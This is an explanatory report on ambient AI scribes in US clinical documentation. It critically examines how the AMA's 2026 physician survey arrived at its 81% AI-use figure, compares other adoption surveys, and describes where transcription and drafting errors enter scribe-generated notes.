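# AI Scribes and Clinical Documentation in the AMA's 2026 Physician Survey

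## Clinical notes, burnout and the arrival of AI scribes

An ambient AI scribe is software that records a clinician's conversation with a patient and drafts the visit note for the clinician to check and sign. Several large US health systems began giving them to staff in 2023, hoping to reduce the time physicians spend on notes and the burnout that goes with it. In March 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the national association of US physicians, reported that 81% of physicians use AI professionally. That figure covers many uses besides scribes and doesn't measure whether scribes save time. The case for scribes depends on how burdensome notes were before scribes arrived.

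### What a visit note is for

After almost every appointment, a clinician writes a note. This is usually the physician who saw the patient, but nurse practitioners, physician assistants and residents (doctors still in training) write notes too. KFF Health News describes a fairly ordinary note from a 30-minute visit to a primary care practice in Media, Pennsylvania. It had sections for the patient's medical history and physical exam, followed by an assessment and treatment plan for her rheumatoid arthritis and hot flashes. She could read it at home on the patient portal, the website where patients see their records.

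Clinicians write notes mainly so that the next clinician to see the patient, or the same one six months later, knows what the patient reported, what the exam found and why the physician chose a treatment. Notes also support billing, because US insurers pay more for more complex visits and the note has to justify the level of complexity billed. They are legal records too, and lawyers in malpractice suits use them as evidence of what happened during the visit. A couple of lines might be enough to remind the doctor who wrote them, but they wouldn't satisfy an auditor, so notes tend to be longer than care alone would require.

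Most US clinicians now write their notes in an electronic health record (EHR), the computer system that holds a patient's diagnoses, medications, test results and history. In *Impact of artificial intelligence on electronic health record-related burnouts among healthcare professionals*, Sarraf and Ghasempour (2025) credit EHRs with reducing medication errors and improving adherence to clinical guidelines. But EHRs also gave physicians a great deal of clerical work. The review cites an estimate that physicians in outpatient clinics spend about 49% of their time on the EHR and desk work, and 33% on direct clinical contact with patients and staff.

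### How long the notes take

Documentation takes an average of 2.3 hours for every 8 hours of patient care, according to *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues), a study of AI scribes at five academic medical centers published in JAMA in April 2026. The figure comes from *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* (Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed EHR logs from November 2021 through April 2022 for 200,081 physicians at 396 organizations. All of these physicians used Epic's EHR, which counts only active time and stops the clock after five seconds without a keystroke or mouse movement.

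The "8 hours" are hours in which the physician had appointments scheduled, but the time spent on notes can fall outside them. A part-time physician who has 20 hours of appointments a week and spends 5.75 hours on notes also averages 2.3 hours per 8. Scaling the figures this way lets researchers compare physicians with very different schedules.

Physicians spent a total of 5.8 hours in the EHR per 8 scheduled hours. Besides documentation, this included 1.1 hours reviewing charts, 0.8 hours placing orders, 0.8 hours on their inbox and 0.8 hours on other tasks. Note-writing made up about 40% of EHR time, so software that only drafts notes does not directly reduce the other 60%. EHR time varied widely by specialty. Infectious disease physicians spent 8.4 hours and primary care physicians 7.3, while orthopedists spent 3.3 and anesthesiologists 2.5. The clinicians in the JAMA study started somewhat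 above the national average for documentation, at 2.68 hours for those who later received a scribe and 2.55 for the rest.

Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025) write in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* that physicians spend more than half their workday documenting in the EHR. The national logs don't support that figure for notes alone, although a five-second timeout will miss some of the time physicians spend thinking about a sentence. The figure fits total EHR time much better.

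### Work outside work

Physicians do a large share of their EHR work when no patients are scheduled. Holmgren and colleagues found that 3.4 of the 5.8 hours fell during clinic hours, which Epic counts from 30 minutes before the day's first appointment to 30 minutes after the last. Another 1.2 hours fell earlier or later on clinic days, and 1.3 hours fell on days with no appointments. Researchers call the last two amounts together "work outside work", which came to about 2.5 hours, or 42% of the total.

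Many people call work outside work "pajama time", but the two terms can mean different things. In *Association Between Electronic Health Record Time and Quality of Care Metrics*, a study of primary care physicians, pajama time runs from 5:30 pm to 7:00 am and includes weekends. A physician with a morning clinic who finishes her notes at 3 pm would therefore add to her work outside work but not to her pajama time. Published estimates vary a good deal because of such differences in definition. *Characterization of Electronic Health Record Use Outside Scheduled Clinic Hours* used pediatricians' actual appointment schedules and found that 15% of EHR time fell outside work hours. Earlier estimates, based on fixed clock times, ranged from 12% to 30%. Some work outside work may not reduce a physician's free time, because some employers set hours aside for EHR tasks. Holmgren and colleagues could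 not separate out those hours.

Physicians do much of this work on evenings and weekends, which might lead to burnout. Rotenstein and colleagues cite several studies that connect the two. One of them, a 2020 study of primary care clinicians by Adler-Milstein and colleagues, linked after-hours EHR time and message volume to exhaustion, but not to cynicism. These are correlations, and the cause could run either way. Long evenings at the computer may wear physicians out, but exhausted physicians may also write notes more slowly, and a badly staffed clinic could cause both problems. Reducing after-hours work might therefore reduce burnout by less than the correlations suggest.

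### How questionnaires measure burnout and task load

Burnout is a psychological syndrome that develops under prolonged stress at work. Sarraf and Ghasempour list three components: emotional exhaustion, depersonalization (a detached attitude toward patients) and a reduced sense of personal accomplishment. Researchers measure it with questionnaires that differ in length, content and threshold for burnout.

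The shortest burnout measure in common use is a single question from a survey called the Mini-Z. Clinicians pick one of five statements, and researchers usually count anyone who scores 3 or more as burned out. That is a fairly low bar, since a score of 3 means that the clinician is "beginning to burn out" and has at least one symptom, such as emotional exhaustion. In the study by Olson and colleagues, 51.9% of clinicians met this cut-off before they had used a scribe, while 18.4% scored 4 or more, which the researchers treated as severe burnout. The cut-off also determines which improvements are counted. With a cut-off of 3, a clinician who moves from 3 to 2 leaves the burned-out group, but one who improves by the same amount, from 5 to 4, stays in it.

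The Professional Fulfillment Index, which researchers at Stanford developed for physicians, has ten questions on burnout, four about exhaustion from work and six about detachment from patients and colleagues. Physicians answer each on a scale from 0 to 4, and an average of 1.33 or more counts as burnout. Another six questions measure how fulfilling physicians find their work. The Mini-Z question mainly measures exhaustion, so a burnout rate from one questionnaire can't be converted into a rate on the other.

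Task load is a narrower idea that describes how mentally demanding, hurried and effortful a particular task feels. The questions come from a six-item index that NASA developed. Research on physicians usually keeps four items (mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort) and drops frustration and performance, which overlap with burnout. Each item runs from 0 to 100, so the total can reach 400. Olson and colleagues also dropped physical demand, asked only about writing notes, and converted the result to a 10-point scale. Their clinicians averaged 7.1 before they had a scribe. Studies of task load generally report a change in points rather than the share of physicians above a threshold, so the length of the scale matters. A 20-point drop is large on a 100-point scale but modest on a 400-point one.

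### Dictation, new billing rules and human scribes

Clinicians had several ways of writing notes before AI. Of the 263 clinicians Olson and colleagues surveyed across six health systems in 2024, 85% had used templates or stored phrases, 83% had typed, 47% had dictated and 16% had worked with human scribes. Most of these methods speed up typing, but the clinician still has to compose the note. Even a physician who dictates has to work out what to say, usually after the patient has left.

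Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, changed its documentation and coding rules for office visits in January 2021, with little effect on the time physicians spent writing notes. In *Physician Electronic Health Record Use*, a study of 18,392 physicians in four specialties, average documentation time per visit eventually fell by 6.6 seconds in orthopedics and 16.2 seconds in internal medicine, with the other two in between. Documentation time had already been falling slowly before the change.

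Human scribes went further because they take over the writing itself. A scribe sits in the exam room, or listens remotely, and drafts the note while the clinician talks with the patient. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, credits them with some success in reducing burnout. Olson and colleagues cite a study of 37 primary care physicians in which the odds of burnout were 85% lower with remote scribes, though it ran in 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic was also affecting burnout. They also cite a three-month pilot in which remote scribes cut after-hours documentation by 1.1 minutes per visit, or 22 minutes on a day with 20 visits. But across the small studies of human and AI scribes that Olson and colleagues reviewed, scribing did not reliably reduce after-hours documentation or let clinicians see more patients.

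Human scribes never became standard, which Rotenstein and colleagues attribute to cost and the supply of workers. A scribe can follow only one clinician at a time, so a practice that wants scribes for 50 physicians seeing patients at once has to find, train and pay about 50 people.

### The ambient scribe and two accounts of its progress

An ambient AI scribe is software that does the same job. It listens to the visit and drafts a note. Kaiser Permanente says doctors using its system can edit the draft before adding it to the medical record. An ambient AI scribe drafted the note from the Pennsylvania visit.

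AI scribes spread fast in some places. The Permanente Medical Group, whose physicians treat Kaiser Permanente's patients in Northern California, introduced them in late 2023. About a year later, they had covered more than 2.5 million patient encounters, according to the American Medical Association's *AI scribes save 15,000 hours—and restore the human side of medicine* (2025). Elsewhere, scribes were still new. Only 4 of the 263 clinicians in the study by Olson and colleagues had ever used an ambient scribe other than the one being studied.

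Hospital executives get much of their news about scribes from the trade press. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) appeared on July 31, 2026, in HIT Consultant, a site that covers health information technology. Komal Garewal is a former head of operations and client services at MedStartr, a crowdfunding platform for healthcare companies. Writing for leaders of health systems, Garewal argues that they should now be asking when to deploy generative AI, not if, and that they are buying tools faster than they train people to use them. The article opens with the AMA's 81% and presents no new data. It compiles other people's surveys and studies, including an estimate of the hours that scribes saved at Permanente and the smaller savings from the JAMA study.

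That figure comes from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which the association's Center for Digital Health and AI published in March. The AMA surveyed 1,692 physicians between January 15 and February 2, after earlier rounds in 2023 and 2024, to track how physicians use AI, what they think of it and what would persuade them to use it more. The association has a stake in the answers because it speaks for physicians in policy debates and wants them to shape how AI enters medicine. In the survey's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, AMA chief executive John Whyte said the technology should "enhance—not replace" physicians. The AMA also publishes JAMA, and one of its past presidents, Jesse Ehrenfeld, co-wrote the five-center scribe study.

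Whyte's point about replacement also explains why the survey's title says "augmented intelligence", the AMA's term for what almost everyone else calls "artificial intelligence". The AMA still shortens it to AI. Health Data Management's *Clinicians increasingly turn to AI as timely relief for burdensome tasks* quotes the association's definition, which stresses AI's "assistive role". The term expresses a position on what AI should do in medicine, but it refers to the same kind of software. The American Medical Association article on Permanente's scribes glosses it as "also known as artificial intelligence".

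## What the AMA survey asked and which uses physicians reported

The 81% comes from a single question. The American Medical Association gave physicians a list of 17 ways to use AI, which it calls use cases, and asked which they "currently incorporate" into their practice. Physicians could tick as many as they liked, tick "none of the above", or answer that they weren't sure which AI tools their practice had.

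### The list of use cases

The AMA didn't print the whole list in its 2026 report. But 15 of the 17 items go back to the 2024 round, and Lozovatsky (2025), in *Opportunities & Tensions*, a set of slides on that round's results, names all of them. Six involve writing or paperwork:

- documenting visits, charts or billing codes
- writing progress notes, care plans or discharge instructions
- summarizing charts
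- drafting replies to patients' portal messages
- translating
- handling insurance pre-authorization

Another six uses support clinical work: summaries of medical research and standards of care, assistive diagnosis, prediction of health risks and treatment outcomes, triage, analysis of data from wearable devices, and surgical simulation. The remaining three are customer service chatbots, health recommendations for patients, and forecasts of demand and staffing. In 2026 the AMA added two uses to the survey: chatbots that deal with patients' clinical questions and simulated patients for training.

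This definition of AI use is very broad. A physician who once had software translate a leaflet into Spanish could count as a user, as does one who records every visit with a scribe. The AMA published no figures on how often physicians use AI at work, but 35% said they use it daily in their personal lives.

The phrase "your practice" is also a bit ambiguous. A physician in a large group might tick chart summaries because her colleagues have the feature, even if she never opens it. The AMA describes the answers as physicians' reports of their own AI use, but in its chart it labels those who ticked nothing "No use cases present in practice", which describes the workplace.

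### Who answered

The survey included 1,692 physicians. The median respondent had been in practice for 20 years, spent 35 hours a week on direct patient care and worked in a practice of 26 physicians. Group practices employed 38% of respondents, hospitals employed 24%, and 11% practiced alone. A quarter worked in primary care and a fifth in hospital-based specialties, a group that usually includes radiologists and anesthesiologists, who have few office visits for a scribe to record.

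Participation was voluntary. The AMA doesn't report a response rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the 1,692 respondents were most of the physicians it invited or a tiny fraction of them. It also doesn't mention weighting the results to correct for groups that were over- or underrepresented in the sample. For the 2024 round, the AMA used the online platform Qualtrics and its own Physician Professional Data file, a database of US physicians, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AMA Survey* (2025). The database is a sensible place to find physicians, but using it doesn't help much if those who reply differ from those who don't.

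The 81% is a share of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question about use cases, but press accounts, including Garewal's, tend to give it alongside the full 1,692. The number of answers ranges from 1,692 on whether AI helps with patient care to 1,163 on whether it erodes skills, probably because many physicians stopped partway. The AMA counted partial responses for the first time in 2026, after leaving out anyone who didn't finish in 2023 and 2024.

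Of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question on use cases, about 966, or 72%, ticked at least one item. Another 350 gave no answer, which could matter quite a lot. If none of them used AI, the share across the whole sample would be 57%, and if all of them did, it would be 78%. Neither extreme is likely, but physicians with little interest in AI may well have been quicker to abandon a survey about it, in which case 72% is somewhat too high.

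### How 72% became 81%

The AMA's chart divides the answers into three groups. Seventy-two percent of physicians ticked at least one use case, which the AMA calls "explicit AI use". Another 19% reported no use, and 9% were unsure which AI use cases their practice offers. The AMA adds the 72% to the 9% and labels the total "any awareness or use".

Elsewhere the AMA drops the word "awareness". In the same report's opening summary, it writes that over 80% of respondents "currently use AI in a professional context". *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026), an article for the AMA's news service, calls the 81% a "use rate". *Physicians' AI use doubles in 3 years*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, keeps the AMA's label in its list of findings but opens by describing more than four in five physicians as "regularly using" AI, a frequency that the published figures on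 professional use can't establish.

The 9% of physicians who aren't sure what AI tools their practices have don't fit either label, because they haven't reported using one and "awareness" implies knowing. Some of them probably do use AI without realizing it, since software companies often add AI features to programs that physicians already have. Lozovatsky's slides report that in 2024, 54% of physicians weren't entirely sure whether they used AI tools for administrative work and 42% weren't entirely sure about clinical work. The true share of users could therefore be above 72%, but that doesn't justify counting every uncertain physician as a user.

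### Comparing 2026 with earlier rounds

The AMA's headline figure also measures different things in different years.

| Round | Ticked at least one use case | Uncertain | No reported use | AMA's headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 38% | Not an option | 62% | 38% |
| 2024 | 48% | 18% | 34% | 66% |
| 2026 | 72% | 9% | 19% | 81% |

The 2023 survey had no "uncertain" option, so physicians who weren't sure had to tick a use case or report none, and most probably reported none. Comparing 81% with 38% therefore counts uncertain physicians as users in 2026 but mostly as non-users in 2023. Explicit use is comparable across the surveys, and it rose from 38% to 48% to 72%. Reported use therefore nearly doubled (a 1.9-fold increase) in about two and a half years, slightly less than the "more than double" that both O'Reilly and Garewal report.

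The headline series is much more misleading about when the growth happened. It rose 28 points between 2023 and 2024 and 15 points between 2024 and 2026, which suggests that adoption slowed. But growth in explicit use sped up, from 10 points in the first interval to 24 in the second. The two intervals are about equally long, since Healthcare Innovation dates the earlier rounds to August 2023 and November 2024.

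Henry (2025), in *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*, also for the AMA's news service, reported a 78% jump in use from 2023 to 2024, but explicit use had risen by only about 26%. Lozovatsky's slides contain the same mistake, listing 66% as the share of physicians who "currently use" at least one of the 15 use cases. The AMA's later breakdown puts that share at 48%, with the other 18% uncertain.

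Even the explicit-use series isn't fully consistent, because the 2026 list had two more items. The AMA warns that its changes to the questionnaire limit strict comparison between rounds, and that some of the growth may come from physicians getting better at recognizing AI in software they already had. The uncertain group shrank by 9 percentage points between 2024 and 2026 while explicit use grew by 24, which gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. If all 9 points came from physicians recognizing a tool they already used, the other 15 points of growth would still have come from the fall in "no reported use".

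### The most common uses

For 2026 the AMA published the shares for the seven most common use cases.

| Use case | 2024 | 2026 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% | +26 |
| Creation of discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| Documentation of billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% | +7 |
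| Generation of chart summaries | 12% | 28% | +16 |
| Draft responses to patient portal messages | 9% | 19% | +10 |
| Translation services | 14% | 18% | +4 |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% | +5 |

Using AI for research summaries grew far more than any other use, and only 6% of physicians had reported it in 2023. Documentation of billing codes, charts or visit notes was the most common use in 2024 but had fallen into a tie for third by 2026, although it still grew, more slowly than most other uses. The rise in the AMA's headline figure therefore comes more from physicians looking things up than from getting help with their notes.

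The AMA also has a business interest in research summaries. O'Reilly mentions that the JAMA Network, the AMA's family of journals, agreed in 2025 to supply content to OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' medical questions. OpenEvidence estimates that 40% of US doctors use it every day. That looks high next to the 39% in the AMA survey who reported using any AI tool for research summaries, at any frequency.

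The AMA also reports that physicians have an average of 2.3 use cases, up from 1.1 in 2023. It doesn't say whether that average includes physicians who selected none, but the table makes it fairly clear that it does. The seven shares add up to 179%, or 1.79 uses per respondent. Dividing by the 72% who selected at least one gives about 2.5 uses per user from these seven items alone, which is already more than 2.3.

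The average number of AI uses per physician rose from 1.1 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2026. If that average includes everyone who answered, AI users reported an average of about 2.9 uses in 2023 and 3.2 in 2026. Most of the increase would then come from new users, with existing users adding relatively few uses.

### How precise the shares are

Suppose the 1,342 physicians were a random sample of all US physicians. The 28% for documentation of billing codes, charts or visit notes would then have a 95% margin of error of

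1.96 × √(0.28 × 0.72 ÷ 1,342) ≈ 0.024,

or about 2.4 percentage points either way. The true share would probably lie between 25.6% and 30.4%. The increase from 21% in 2024 has a larger margin, because both rounds contribute some error. It comes to 7 points, give or take 3.3, so luck in who happened to answer is unlikely to explain it.

But the sample isn't random, because physicians chose whether to take part, and those who use AI may have been keener to answer a survey about it. If physicians who use AI for documentation were one and a half times as likely to answer as those who don't, a true share of about 21% would appear as 28% in the survey. This 7-point error is roughly three times the margin above, and a larger sample wouldn't reduce it. The survey could also understate use if the heaviest users were too busy to answer.

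Two British surveys of general practitioners (GPs), or family doctors, show how much results from voluntary samples can differ. *Ambient AI in primary care*, which recruited GPs online through the website Doctors.net.uk, found that 14% of 1,003 respondents were using ambient scribes in August 2025. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, published May 2026) reported 40% among 598 GPs. Some of the gap could reflect growth in use, since 39% of the earlier group intended to start using a scribe soon, but differences in who answered probably explain some of it too.

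If AI users were equally overrepresented in every round, the AMA's figure for each year would be too high, but the trend would be roughly right. There is no way to check this without response rates. The AMA also described its respondents' specialties differently from year to year, which makes it hard to tell whether the mix changed.

### Where scribes could be in the list

The AMA's 17 use cases don't include ambient scribes by name, so a physician who used one would have had to choose a category for it. One plausible choice is "documentation of billing codes, medical charts, or visit notes" (28%). Another is the category that combines discharge instructions and care plans with progress notes, which record how a patient is doing at each visit (30%).

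Both categories also include software other than scribes. A physician could tick the 28% category because a program suggests billing codes from notes she types herself, or the 30% category because she asks a chatbot to write discharge instructions in plain English. Neither use involves recording a conversation, so the share of physicians who use scribes could be well below 28%.

The two shares may also overlap, so the total using AI for notes isn't necessarily 58%. A scribe user could reasonably tick both boxes, since her software drafts something that is both a visit note and a progress note. The combined share of physicians is between 30%, if everyone who ticked the smaller category also ticked the larger one, and 58%, if nobody ticked both. The AMA could work out the exact figure from its data but hasn't published it.

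### What physicians expected by the end of 2026

The AMA also asked when physicians expected to start using each use case. It reports the share who were already using it or expected to within the year:

| Use case | Using or expecting to use by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 70% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 65% |
| Chart summaries | 64% |
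| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 61% |
| Translation | 57% |
| Draft replies to portal messages | 50% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 45% |
| Insurance pre-authorization | 43% |
| Prediction of health risks, quality gaps and outcomes | 41% |
| Health recommendations for patients | 40% |

The 28% figure for current use of documentation tools and the 61% figure for use in under a year have different bases. The AMA asked about timing only if physicians had rated the use case at least 3 out of 5 for relevance to their practice, and it gives the number of respondents as 1,040. Even if all 1,040 answered about documentation, 61% of them is 634 physicians, or 47% of the 1,342 who answered the question on current use. An increase from 28% to at most 47% would still be large, but much smaller than one from 28% to 61%.

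Physicians have also been too optimistic before. Lozovatsky's slides give the equivalent forecast from fall 2024, when 31% said they were using AI for documentation or would start immediately and another 24% expected to start within a year, for a total of 55%. About 14 months later, only 28% of respondents reported using it. The 2024 forecast may have left out physicians who found the use case irrelevant, which would make the gap look larger than it was. But scaling the 55% down in the same proportion as in 2026 gives about 43%, which is still above 28%.

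Physicians may have answered sincerely, but many of them don't choose their own software. A physician might expect to have a scribe by December and then wait another year for her employer to buy one.

### Counting physicians who use scribes

Other surveys have asked about scribes more directly. Doximity's *State of AI in Medicine* (2026) comes closest to a count of US physicians who use them. Doximity, an online network for medical professionals, surveyed its members in March and April 2025 and again between November 2025 and January 2026. Between the two surveys, the share using voice-based documentation tools, such as ambient listening or AI scribes, rose from 20% to 29%. This category may still include some AI dictation, but it excludes billing software and discharge instructions.

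The near match between Doximity's 29% and the AMA's 28% is probably a coincidence, because the AMA's category is wider and the two samples contain different kinds of physicians. Doximity surveyed 3,151 physicians in 15 specialties, mostly ones with many office visits, such as family medicine, cardiology and psychiatry. It left out radiology, anesthesiology, emergency medicine and general surgery. Since scribes are most useful to physicians who spend their day talking with patients, the share of all US physicians using them was probably somewhat below 29%.

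Doximity cautions that its sample is not "population-based" and that the results may not apply to physicians in general. It also has a commercial interest in AI, because it offers its members AI search and documentation tools. Physicians didn't need to have used AI or Doximity's tools to take part, but members of a technology company's network who agree to answer questions about AI may be more enthusiastic about it than other physicians.

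In Doximity's winter survey, 63% of physicians said they were using AI in their practice, compared with 72% in the AMA's survey at about the same time. The samples differ, but the AMA's list of 17 examples probably also raised its figure by reminding physicians of tools they wouldn't otherwise have thought of as AI.

AI use has continued to grow since then. In Doximity's winter survey, 74% of AI users, or about 47% of all respondents, used it at least daily. In August, Hughes (2026) reported in *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains* that more than 65% of physicians in another Doximity survey used AI daily or weekly. By November, more than half were using it daily, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*. These figures cover all kinds of AI, and Vaidya describes a shift from administrative tasks towards clinical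 ones such as searching the medical literature. This growth is a reason to treat the AMA's shares as a snapshot of last winter, but the figures don't measure how many more physicians have started using scribes.

### Counting hospitals and health systems

Larger figures for scribe adoption usually count organizations. The best documented comes from *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), a study in the American Journal of Managed Care by Ilana Graetz and a colleague at Emory University. They found that 1,744 of the 2,784 US hospitals using Epic's EHR (62.6%) had adopted an ambient AI tool by June 2025. They had no outside funding and reported no conflicts of interest.

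The researchers began with Epic's online marketplace, which listed 12 products for ambient documentation. With Epic's permission, they obtained a list of the health systems that had implemented or were implementing at least one of these products. They matched hospitals to health systems by website address and counted a hospital as an adopter if its health system was on the list.

This method can overstate how many hospitals use scribes. If a system with 20 hospitals was installing a scribe at one of them, all 20 would count, even if no physician had used it yet. The researchers acknowledge that partial rollouts may have led them to misclassify some hospitals. Later accounts can leave out this caveat. For example, Akula (2026) wrote that the 1,744 hospitals "had deployed" a tool in *Beyond the AI Scribe*, an opinion piece published on HIT Consultant a week after Garewal's article.

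The figure also covers only hospitals that use Epic, which are 42% of the 6,561 hospitals the researchers identified. The 1,744 adopters are 27% of all 6,561. That share is not an estimate of national adoption, because the study had no data on scribes at hospitals with other EHRs, which can also buy them. Among Epic hospitals, the researchers estimated adoption at 70% for nonprofits and 29% for for-profits, after adjusting for size, location and other characteristics. Hospitals with stronger finances were also more likely to have a scribe.

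Garewal uses a different figure, 68% adoption of AI for clinical note-taking, from Eliciting Insights' survey of executives at 120 US health systems. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* describes Eliciting Insights as a go-to-market research firm, meaning that it studies how companies can sell their products. Such a firm's clients would generally like to hear that the market is growing. *Where AI Adoption Is Growing for Health Systems* (Asser, 2026) gives the survey category as "clinical note-taking/ambient listening", which matches scribes better than anything on the AMA's list. It reports that adoption grew 62% in a year, which implies that about 42% of systems had such tools in 2025.

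Eliciting Insights also asked separately about software that improves clinical documentation (43%) and software for coding (36%). The AMA survey covers all of these with one item.

It isn't entirely clear what "adoption" meant to the executives. Garewal writes that 75% of the systems "have implemented or plan to implement" at least one AI application, while Fierce Healthcare and Asser both report that 75% are already using one. If Garewal's wording is accurate, the 68% for note-taking may also include systems that only plan to use AI for it. The sample is also small, so even if the 120 systems were chosen at random, the 68% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

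Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting* describes a survey led by Duke Health researchers in which all 43 participating health systems reported some activity toward adopting ambient notes. Such activity can be far less than routine use.

A health system can make scribes available to all its clinicians and still write most of its notes without them. Vanderbilt's health system launched its scribe across the whole organization at once, and 1,223 clinicians had used it by March 31, 2025, but only 20.1% of visit notes involved the scribe, according to Vanderbilt University's *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026). A survey of health systems would count Vanderbilt as one adopter regardless of how many notes involved the scribe.

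Adoption has been higher in some places. In *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned*, Bruce (2026) reported in June that scribe adoption at Stanford Health Care had reached 48%, compared with the 30% executives had expected by then. But adoption rates don't show how much each clinician uses the software. Among the British GPs whom Derksen and colleagues surveyed, some used a scribe in 5% of their consultations and others in all of them.

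## How an ambient scribe produces a note and where errors enter

When a clinician turns on a scribe, it transcribes the conversation and rewrites the transcript as a draft note, which the clinician corrects and signs. Errors can enter at every step. Early errors tend to carry through because the language model that writes the draft works mainly from the transcript and can't detect wrong words in it.

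In an invented example, Mr. Dunn, who is 58 and has high blood pressure, started taking amlodipine six weeks ago. He tells Dr. Weiss that his ankles swell in the evenings, so he skips the pill about two days a week. She reads out his blood pressure, 152 over 92, presses on his ankles and says both are a little swollen. She doesn't listen to his lungs. She tells him to stop amlodipine, start losartan at 50 mg a day, have a blood test in two weeks and come back in six.

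### Consent and recording

Before they start, Dr. Weiss tells Mr. Dunn that software will record the conversation and asks whether he minds. Clinicians at Kaiser Permanente also ask patients first, according to the organization's own article, *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* (Greene). Some states, including California, require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. *Patient perspective on AI scribes* (Baum, 2026) argues that patients accept scribes if physicians handle the consent conversation well, and offers a sample consent form. Most patients seem to agree. In a trial at UCLA Health, fewer than 10% declined, according to the trade site 24x7. Some patients, though, may find it awkward to refuse a doctor who is waiting to begin.

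The recording can fail for ordinary reasons. *Ambient scribe in general practice* reports that Dutch general practitioners used a scribe in most consultations, but not when they forgot to switch it on, had technical trouble or were carrying out a procedure.

A microphone also misses whatever nobody says aloud. If Dr. Weiss had pressed on Mr. Dunn's ankles in silence, the scribe could not have reported the swelling. Clinicians who use ambient scribes therefore have to describe their exams aloud as they go. Body language is harder to describe in front of the patient. *Beyond human ears* points out that a human scribe might notice visible distress that an audio recording can't capture.

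Adding a camera may reduce omissions, but the scribe can still record information incorrectly. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that processed video of simulated medication histories. It got 46 of 2,160 pieces of information wrong, or about 2%. Ten of these errors were omissions and 36 were incorrect entries, including a prawn allergy recorded as no known allergies.

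### From sound to transcript

The software next has to pick out speech from other noise, work out who is speaking (diarization) and turn the sounds into words. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, a study of a rollout in England, groups diarization with the microphones and voice detection that prepare speech for later processing.

Drug names are a common problem. At a cardiology clinic that used a scribe in Dutch, the scribe transcribed pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, as the Dutch word for "plant care" and nebivolol, a heart drug, as a statement that the patient "reports no fun", according to *Transforming Cardiology with AI*. Mistakes like these are fairly safe because any cardiologist who reads the draft will notice them. A wrong name that belongs to a real drug is more dangerous. The camera-equipped scribe recorded a combination of dutasteride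 and tamsulosin, which treats an enlarged prostate, as solifenacin and tamsulosin. That is also a real combination, so a tired reader could easily miss the error.

An AI scribe can transcribe every word correctly and still change a note's meaning by attributing words to the wrong person. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, collected examples from physicians at UC Davis Health in California. One draft listed an anxiety medication for the patient when the patient's spouse was the one taking it. Background conversation can also introduce errors. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* reports that physicians at an orthopedic office scored 6 of 68 AI notes at 3 or less out of 5 because of critical inaccuracies. In five of the six, the software had included unrelated background words or fragments of conversation.

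Transcripts are usually good but rarely perfect. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care and found that none consistently produced error-free transcripts or notes, and that all six left out words or information at least once. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, warns that speech recognition errors could make notes less faithful for underrepresented groups of speakers, which could leave some patients with systematically worse records.

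### From transcript to draft

A language model then rewrites the transcript as a note. Many notes follow the SOAP format, which stands for subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and exam findings), assessment (what the clinician thinks is going on) and plan. At the orthopedic office, the draft arrived in 48 seconds on average.

Writing a note takes more judgment than transcribing speech. As *For the record* explains, someone or something has to select what matters clinically, organize it and decide what to leave out. Language models can do parts of this well. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a scribe turned an exchange about hearing voices into the standard phrase "denied auditory hallucinations" without losing the meaning. But participants described another draft that called a patient's mood "euphoric"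 when it wasn't.

The scribe's draft for Mr. Dunn, which is invented like the rest of the visit, has one omission and one made-up detail:

| Section | Scribe's draft | After Dr. Weiss's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Started amlodipine six weeks ago. Ankles swell in the evenings. | Started amlodipine six weeks ago. Ankles swell in the evenings. **Skips about two doses a week because of this.** |
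| Objective | Blood pressure 152/92. Mild swelling of both ankles. Lungs clear. | Blood pressure 152/92. Mild swelling of both ankles. |
| Assessment | High blood pressure, not controlled on amlodipine. Swelling is probably a side effect. | High blood pressure, not controlled on amlodipine, **with missed doses**. Swelling is probably a side effect. |
| Plan | Stop amlodipine. Start losartan 50 mg daily. Blood test in two weeks. Return in six weeks. | No change |

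The sentence in the assessment is accurate, but the draft leaves out that Mr. Dunn had been skipping his amlodipine pills, so the next doctor to read it would conclude that the drug hadn't worked.

"Lungs clear" is the made-up detail. Researchers call such additions hallucinations or fabrications. Notes about swollen ankles often mention the lungs because heart failure can affect both, so a language model could plausibly add the phrase. It could also cause harm, since a later reader would think Dr. Weiss had checked the lungs.

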